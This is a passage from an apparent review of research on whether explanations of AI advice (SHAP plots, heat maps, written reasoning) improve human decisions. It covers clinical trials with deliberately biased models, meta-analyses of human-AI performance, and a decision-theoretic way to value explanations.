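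The false ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", wrote one participant, who decided that the spike made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result matched SHAP's, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same corrupted data, so it could not rule out an error in the data. Others relied on the tool's reputation. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another admitted to not fully grasping SHAP values but assumed that the tool showed them for a reason. Two participants largely lost faith in the tools, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

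Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw ready-made plots of the same models. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, roughly two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

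Some participants could come up with a reason for almost any result. One who was shown the correct plots approved of the model predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Depending on the plot, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately describe the axis that showed the scores, and around half didn't understand it at all.

People who used the readable model answered factual questions about the plots more accurately and found the work less taxing than people who used SHAP. They were more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the data, and no less willing to deploy the model.

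Everyone in both studies had an explanation tool, so Kaur and colleagues can't show whether the tools made data scientists better or worse at finding faults. Most of the eleven also didn't know the dataset. A data scientist who works with the same customer records every week might find it stranger to see so many 38-year-olds. The results do undermine the assumption that technically trained people will use these plots to check a model, because the participants mostly took the plots as an answer.

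### Biased models and chest X-rays

American regulatory guidance has suggested explanations as a safeguard against errors by medical AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

Each clinician worked through up to nine vignettes, or written cases, about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and could choose more than one. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions, to set a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and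 three from deliberately biased ones. The last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. A randomly chosen 226 of the clinicians also saw the model's explanations, which were heat maps over the X-rays, while the other 231 saw only its predictions.

One of the researchers told Axios that one model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients and that its heat map highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The team meant such maps to be obviously wrong. Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that they had expected clinicians to see that the model was using irrelevant areas and disregard it.

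| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than standard predictions raised it. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patient didn't have. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of those points, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

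Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is too wide to fully support that conclusion, because it includes the possibility that heat maps undid more than half of the harm. Even then, clinicians would have done better without the biased model. The heat maps also seem to have added about 1.5 points when the model was sound. If clinicians had used them mainly to catch errors, we would expect nearly all of the benefit to come with the biased models.

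In the trial, biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. This is evidence that explanations were a weak safeguard, but it gives no sign that they were harmful. People sometimes cite the trial as if explanations had caused the fall in accuracy. Afroogh and colleagues, arguing that transparency can be counterproductive, report the 9.1-point fall with explanations but leave out the larger fall without them.

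### Vignettes, training and poor explanations

Each of these experiments invites the objection that it wasn't a fair test. For the clinical trial there are three versions of this.

The first is that the clinicians responded to vignettes in a web survey rather than treating patients. On a ward they could have examined the patient again or ordered another test. They would have had more reason to be careful, but they would also have been busier. Half of the AI-assisted cases used biased models, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate.

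Evidence from real wards is scarce. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Among the studies they considered most reliable, only one put the system into live use. In that study, 45 emergency physicians were given an accurate model with heat maps and didn't change their diagnoses. Physicians who ignore a system get no benefit from its good predictions, though they also can't be misled by biased ones. Because the model was accurate, the study provides little evidence on whether heat maps help physicians catch errors.

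The second objection is that the clinicians were untrained. They were hospital generalists with a median age of 34, and a radiologist might have learned more from the heat maps. The data scientists' results partly support this. Those with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were more sceptical, though the correlations between experience and scepticism were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). But medical experience may work differently. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. A short tutorial is clearly not enough, since the data scientists had one.

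The third is that the explanations were poor. Heat maps do badly on some technical tests, as the last section described, but in this trial they did reveal that something was wrong by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image. They left the rest to the clinician, who had to notice that the bright area was body fat, infer that the model was using weight as a shortcut, and then decide to discard a prediction that might still be right, since an overweight patient can have heart failure. The trial is evidence against assuming that doctors will catch errors because they are shown a heat map, but not against explanations in general, since a better format might help.

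Newer studies haven't removed that doubt. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies. Of the 33 that measured clinicians' trust, 24 reported an increase. Only six of the 51 tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these found that explanations helped, one found no effect, one had mixed results and two found that explanations made things worse. In one of those last two, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately chosen for being wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer cases.

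Six studies are too few to settle much, and most of the wider literature is weak. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The largest of those eight had 118 participants, whom the reviewers describe as non-experts. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

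*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), another review, is slightly more favourable. It describes a study in which researchers varied whether a system's recommendations were right or wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. However, the review also lists this study among those that found signs of over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong outputs.

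### Radiologists with written reasoning

The strongest apparent counterexample comes from a study of text explanations rather than heat maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 published cases, each with a scan. One group had no help. The others had advice from GPT-4, which newer language models have since overtaken, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

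Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures only partly support that. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80% of the cases, so some of the radiologists' advantage may come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists' accuracy was 94% with reasoning and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and reasoning had no significant effect. The percentages imply that only eight cases qualified, so that comparison could easily miss a real benefit. In a statistical model that used all the cases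 and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with reasoning.

Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. When it came without reasoning, they agreed 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether the short accompanying text was accurate. So the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. It compares well mainly with the list of five diagnoses, whose first suggestion radiologists accepted 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, perhaps because a list gives the impression that it covers every possibility. Step-by-step reasoning may well be a better way to present advice, but this experiment doesn't show that radiologists used it to catch mistakes.

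Agreement with a wrong answer is also an unreliable measure, because doctors and models can make the same mistake independently. Researchers can account for this by including consultations without AI, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), where physicians interviewed simulated patients either with an AI system's suggestions or without any diagnostic aid. The researchers expected physicians who saw the suggestions to be more accurate, but also more likely to submit the system's wrong diagnoses. Without such a comparison, researchers may blame the AI for errors that doctors would have made anyway, perhaps including some in the study with 86% compliance.

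Asking users whether an explanation helped can't replace these measurements. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people judged claims with help from an AI system. They rated its written explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but relied on its wrong answers just as much with explanations as without them.

### Drawing attention to the case

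The most effective intervention in the apartment experiments was the red message about bedrooms and bathrooms, which improved people's estimates by about a third of a standard deviation even though it contained no information about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that decision aids could use a second model to flag unusual cases. They also suggest asking users for their own judgment first and hiding a model's internals until somebody wants to see them. The two clinical studies with positive results in Ud Din and colleagues' review used similar approaches. One deliberately added friction to the use of the AI, and the other presented contrasting arguments, as in a courtroom.

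Flags require somebody to know what counts as unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew because they had invented the apartments. An automatic detector would miss some of the model's errors and raise some false alarms, and users might stop checking cases without a flag.

A more drastic option is to withhold doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding potentially harmful ones reversed much of this effect overall. But clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment, possibly because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The test was also easier than hospital use would be, because the researchers decided what to withhold using the patients' true diagnoses, with some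 errors added for realism.

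## Adding explanations to AI advice: single experiments and pooled results

An explanation of an AI's advice might help people catch its errors. It could also persuade them to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored, which matters because a system worth using is right most of the time. To find out whether explanations improve decisions overall, researchers give some people the AI's advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one, then compare how often each group is right. Across dozens of such experiments, the average difference is very small, though some researchers argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how useful the explanations were.

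### An AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) began *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by observing that in several earlier experiments, explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI would have done better still on its own. In one, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation. The apartment experiments had the same problem.

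Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help produce human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. So they picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people are. Workers from Mechanical Turk judged whether 50 beer reviews, or 50 book reviews, were mostly positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, within three percentage points of unaided people's accuracy in pilot studies. Participants earned money for each right answer, and those judging reviews got a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI. After every item they also learned whether they had been right, which few experiments of this kind allow.

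One group worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation of one of these kinds, with about 100 people in each condition:

- The case for the AI's answer. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that LIME scored as most influential, and for law school questions it was a short argument written by a person.
- The case for the AI's answer and for its second choice.
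- An adaptive version, which added the case for the second choice only when the AI was unsure.

The reviews also had an adaptive version with highlights that a researcher had picked by hand, in case LIME's were too poor to help.

Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw reasons for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

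On the beer reviews and the law school questions, people who saw the case for the AI's answer accepted more of its advice, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of about five percentage points on the other eight would cancel a gain of one point on those 42. On the book reviews, the same explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Bansal and colleagues' main claim, that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct, therefore fits the first two tasks better than the third.

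The adaptive version did what its designers hoped, in that people followed the AI less often when it was unsure. They still weren't more accurate. Even among the 25 beer reviews on which the AI was least confident, it was right on 18, so a general increase in doubt would throw away more right answers than it saved. People needed a way to tell which seven were wrong, and the highlights may not have offered one. (A later reanalysis, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), suggests that the explanations of the reviews contained little information that people lacked.)

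### Why easier measures mislead

Experiments like this are slow and expensive. It is much easier to ask people to guess what the AI will say, or whether they like the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these shortcuts produce the same results as the real task.

Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. It explained its judgments by showing four plates it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and had to guess the AI's decision. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

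| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's decision** | | |
| Right guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

Anyone who ran only the guessing task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well. On the real task, people who saw similar plates were much better at overruling the AI's mistakes. Yet they preferred the list of ingredients, trusted it more and found it more helpful. (The preferences from the guessing task did happen to favour the more useful explanation, but nobody could have known that without running the second experiment.)

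Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. People must study the explanation to guess the AI's decision, but they can judge a plate of food after only a glance at the AI's answer. A small follow-up fits this idea. The researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the food, which presumably made them pay more attention. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the guessing task.

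Explanations raised accuracy on the real task from 68% to 74%, so this experiment is sometimes listed among the successes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations, and the significance test seems to have treated each person's 24 answers as if they came from 24 people. The researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment. But unaided participants were right only 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so this was another task where agreeing with the AI more often would help. People with explanations still did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

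Other experiments show the same mismatch between ratings and results. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-picked highlights called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence, though the highlights didn't make them significantly more accurate. The reverse happened in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), where 288 people decided on eight loan applications with different kinds of AI help. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but these improved their accuracy, while feature attributions didn't.

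People may even be satisfied by explanations that contain no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, call these placebic, by analogy with a sugar pill. They taught online workers two chess tactics through practice puzzles, with AI advice whenever someone chose a wrong move. Some people saw only the right move. Others also read either a real explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", or an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing because they already knew that the AI was recommending its best move. Everyone then solved test puzzles without help and rated the AI.

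Shymanski and colleagues report that their results support their main claim, that almost any explanation raises satisfaction compared with none. They also describe the research as unfinished, and they were still changing how they measure performance, so the claim needs support from a completed study. Their point about method doesn't depend on the result. Most user studies compare a new explanation with no explanation, which is like testing a drug against no pill instead of a placebo. If ratings go up, the content of the explanation may not be the reason. A control group given an empty explanation would be easy to add.

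Higher ratings of an AI can also go with more mistakes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help, and looked at how often they dropped a correct first judgment for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were linked to more mistakes. These links between attitudes and behaviour are correlations, so they can't show that trust caused the mistakes, but they suggest how an explanation could help people think and still leave them no better off.

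### The pooled experiments

Single experiments disagree partly because they are small. A meta-analysis can reduce that problem by combining their results. It converts each result into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 papers with 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions or measures. On average, people with AI help did much better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.23,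 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in a study that used the same design for each. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People were right about fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it.

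Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence significantly affected synergy or the gain over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should perhaps put less effort into both and more into dividing the work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments had given people and AI separate sub-tasks fixed in advance.

That advice goes a little beyond the evidence on explanations. The analysis partly compares experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and those also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so it could miss a modest benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, asked a narrower question that is better suited to judging the effect of explanations. The review includes only experiments in which separate groups made the same decisions with and without explanations,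 and only decisions with a right and a wrong answer. The search found 33 studies in 27 articles, and the comparison between explained and unexplained AI covers 7,706 participants.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
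| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the first row comes from the AI's answers, and explanations account for only the 0.09 in the second row. A company could truthfully but misleadingly advertise that explainable AI improves decisions by half a standard deviation.

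The overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, for instance from unclear randomisation or from excluding participants after the groups had been formed. The riskier studies reported larger benefits. Only four of the 33 had a high risk, but without them the estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The interval for the most careful studies reaches 0.14, so their results are compatible with both the overall estimate and no benefit.

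The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance, so it is hard to tell whether Cau and Spano's result for counterfactuals is also due to chance or reflects something about loan decisions.

The results are similar for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) use AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract their results. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes could be used for the second comparison. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish causes. They also checked the agents' work on only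 30 papers for each stage.

### What an effect of 0.09 means

On the beer reviews, individual participants' scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would therefore raise scores by about half a point, or one more right answer in 200 reviews. On a task where people differ more, with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would raise scores by a bit over one point.

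If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person given AI advice with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person given AI advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. When explained AI is compared with no help, the figure would be 64%.

An improvement of half a percentage point could still be worthwhile. A bank that makes a million lending decisions a year would get 5,000 more of them right, if the result carried over. It would have to weigh that gain against the time its staff spend reading explanations, which Haag's analysis doesn't measure. Showing the AI's confidence probably takes less of their time. Some of the studies compared explanations with the AI's answer alone, not with an answer and a confidence score, so part of the 0.09 might be achievable without explanations.

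An effect this small is also very hard to detect in an experiment of normal size. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. With 100 per group, Bansal and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, which is two percentage points on the beer reviews. Their experiment is good evidence against a large benefit but provides almost no evidence about a benefit of half a point. For the same reason, a small study that reports a significant benefit from explanations has probably either found an unusual setting or overestimated the effect.

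The average could reflect a small benefit in most of the settings researchers have tried, which seems to me the simpler reading, or it could hide large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Haag leans towards the second view and concludes that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, but the data offer only mild support for this. Five unusual results produced most of the variation between studies. Without them, the remaining results had an average of about 0.10 and differed little more than chance would predict. This isn't decisive, because leaving out the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

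### Could the participants have learned?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) attribute the pessimism to how researchers design the experiments. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions and no practice. Researchers told participants which answers were right during the main task in only 10 of the 74 papers.

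Feedback matters particularly when an AI explains its advice. Suppose an AI tends to misread sarcastic reviews, and when it does, it highlights words such as "wonderful". Someone who learns the right answer after each review can notice the pattern and start to distrust those highlights. Without feedback, she has no way of knowing that they go with mistakes.

Among conditions with explanations, synergy was −0.31 without feedback (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) and 0.30 with feedback (−0.18 to 0.48). Among conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is.

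The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for the positive estimate includes zero, and that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes from at most five papers, compared with 148 for the negative one. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is between different studies, and those with feedback may also have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The direction of the pattern held each time they adjusted for another feature of the studies, but they added these features one at a time, which can't separate features that tend to occur together.

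The beer, book and law school experiment illustrates this concern. It supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, the second most of any paper. Its participants achieved synergy, but Bansal and colleagues had deliberately chosen an AI that was no better than people, which makes synergy much easier. Everyone got feedback after every item, and adding explanations to a confidence score still brought no benefit. So feedback isn't enough to make explanations useful. It might be necessary, but the experiment couldn't test that because it had no group without feedback.

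Researchers who withhold the right answers often have a reason. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were right, because that would have influenced their trust in the AI. Withholding the answers makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it also meant participants could judge the explanation only by how it looked.

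In many jobs, people learn the outcome of a decision late or never. A bank finds out years later whether a loan was repaid, and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. If explanations only work with quick and accurate feedback, they will work poorly in some of the settings where people most want them.

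*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), which is not among the 74 papers, reports two experiments that varied whether people got feedback on outcomes and whether they saw how the model worked. Feedback reliably led people to move their estimates closer to the AI's. Seeing how the model worked had a modest effect that depended on details of the analysis. Following advice more closely is an improvement only when the advice is good, so this result doesn't settle whether feedback helps people use explanations well.

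### An experiment that could settle it

A bank could run a good version of this experiment with its own loan officers, using old loans whose outcomes it already knows. This avoids the problem of slow feedback, but only for applicants the bank accepted.

All the officers would see the AI's estimate and its confidence. A third would see nothing more, a third would also see an empty explanation, and a third would also see a real one. During a training phase, half of each group would be told after each case whether the loan was repaid. Then everyone would decide on a new set of loans without feedback, so the test would measure what they had learned about the AI. The bank would also need to know how well the officers and the AI each do alone on those loans, and it should choose loans on which the two are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

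If Berger and colleagues are right, real explanations should help officers who had feedback in training more than confidence alone does, and should help the others little or not at all. If feedback helps all three groups equally, officers are learning about the AI's track record and the explanations are irrelevant. If the empty explanation works as well as the real one, the content of the explanation doesn't matter, regardless of what officers write on their feedback forms.

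The bank should report how often officers accepted good advice and how often they accepted bad advice, as well as their overall accuracy, because a gain on one can cancel a loss on the other in the overall figure. If feedback raises the benefit of explanations by 0.5 standard deviations, each of the six groups would need about 125 officers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If feedback raises the benefit by only 0.2, each group would need nearly 800, which probably means several banks would have to work together.

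Even a large experiment could fail if the explanations contain nothing that would help anyone tell a good estimate from a bad one. Feedback can't teach officers to use information that the explanations don't contain, so the bank should check for it before recruiting anyone.

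## Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026), Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation is valuable only if it leads to better results on a definite task, and that anyone proposing a new method should name the task. Other critics had asked for much the same, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman add a way to calculate, using statistical decision theory, the largest improvement an explanation could bring.

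### A decision with a score

They define a decision problem as having four parts: the actions a person can choose from, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each pairing of action and state. Before acting, the person also gets some information, such as the features of the case, a model's prediction, and an explanation.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, since the patient then goes through an invasive procedure for nothing. Skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way. (This is a simplification, because most hospitals would consider a missed disease worse than correctly leaving a healthy patient alone.) A biopsy's expected score therefore equals the patient's risk of disease, so the doctor should order one when the risk is above 50%.

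Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else about them. Ordering a biopsy for everyone would score 0.4 on average, so she does best by never ordering one, which scores 0.5. Now suppose that half of the patients have a dark patch on a scan. Their risk is 70%, and the others' risk is 10%. The doctor should order biopsies for the first group, scoring 0.7, and none for the second, scoring 0.5. Her average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the information in the scan is worth 0.1.

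In general, the best average score that anyone could reach with information V is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

where u(a, s) is the score for action a in state s. For each piece of information v, the formula works out the expected score of every action and takes the highest, and then it averages over everything v could be. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call this the rational benchmark. Their baseline is the best score without any information about the individual case, and the value of the information is the difference between the two.

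Information has value in this sense only if it could change what someone does. If the risks had been 45% with a patch and 35% without one, the doctor would know more about each patient, but she would still never order a biopsy, so the scan would have no value.

### Why a perfect reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

Suppose a model reads the scan and estimates a patient's risk at 70%, and a heat map marks the dark patch. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that for a perfect reasoner, the heat map has no value:

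R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Here X stands for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation. The program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so a perfect reasoner who has both could compute it herself. Seeing the explanation therefore can't raise her best score, and it can't lower it because she can ignore the explanation. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. According to the theorem, a signal produced from another signal, without further information about the state, is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision.

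The result applies to LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. By the same argument, a prediction is useless to a perfect reasoner who already has all the features behind it, so the weakness isn't specific to explanations. The result assumes that the person has all the information the model uses. If the model also used a blood test that the doctor couldn't access, an explanation that listed the test result would give her new information.

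An explanation of this kind can therefore help only by making up for something the person does imperfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman discuss two such shortcomings. First, people may miss some of the information in the features. A doctor who overlooks dark patches will treat every patient as having a 40% risk and score 0.5. If the heat map helps her notice the patches, she scores 0.6, even though the scan already contained everything on the map. Second, people may have the right beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Comparing the explanation with what they know could help them judge whether the prediction is likely to be right and when to follow it.

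Someone who knows nothing about the subject can't use either route, because she can't tell whether a dark patch is a good reason or a bad one. She would need an explanation that conveys the state more directly, for instance by giving the probability that the prediction is correct. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that people often don't count such uncertainty estimates as explainable AI.

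### Three values for one explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities that researchers should compare. In the same example, suppose that doctors working alone recommend a biopsy for 80% of the patients with a patch and 20% of those without. The patients they recommend for biopsy then have a 58% risk, and the others have a 22% risk. Following these recommendations scores 0.54. Suppose also that, in an experiment, doctors score 0.55 when they see the model's prediction and 0.57 when they also see the heat map.

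| Value of the explanation | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | A perfect reasoner with the features, against one without any information about the case | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Potential complementary | A perfect reasoner with people's own judgments and the features, against one with only their judgments | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | Real people with the explanation, against real people without it | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

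The theoretic value is a property of the task. It is the same for any explanation computed from the scan, even a useless one, so researchers can use it to identify tasks that are poorly suited to testing explanations, but not to determine which explanation method is better.

The potential complementary value is the part of this information that people aren't already using, assuming that their judgments reflect everything they know. In a house-price example, knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce a perfect reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If she already had people's own guesses, these features would reduce it by only 9 points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that a model becomes more valuable by itself when it scores higher on a standard test, but that its value to someone who uses it as an assistant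 depends on the joint value of its output and what she already knows.

The behavioural value is an ordinary treatment effect, and it is negative when explanations make decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value. For example, doctors who ordered a biopsy for everyone would score only 0.4, so an explanation that taught them to use the scan properly could raise their score by 0.2.

Hullman recommends calculating the first two values before showing anyone the explanation, and running the experiment only if both are high. The second value requires first asking people for their own judgments on some cases. Knowing both values makes the results easier to interpret. Doctors with the prediction alone were 0.05 short of the benchmark, and the heat map closed 0.02 of that gap, which suggests improving the heat map or training the doctors rather than abandoning the task. Haag's review reports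 a pooled effect of 0.09 standard deviations without showing how much improvement was possible, so the effect could be a small share of a large possible improvement or a reasonable share of a small one.

### Fake hotel reviews and real beer reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their method to two published experiments. One is Lai and Tan's 2018 study of fake hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Online workers each judged whether 20 reviews were genuine, some from TripAdvisor and some written by people paid to invent them. The AI was a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Its heat maps coloured the ten words with the largest weights, and its examples were the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one. Another group saw heat maps that coloured words at random.

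In the reanalysis, heat maps added 0.10 to people's accuracy, examples added 0.08, and random heat maps added 0.07. The last figure is odd, because random colours can't contain any information about whether a review is fake. To interpret it, we need to know what the comparison group saw. These are the accuracies that Lai and Tan reported:

| What people saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
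| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and examples | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heat map | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

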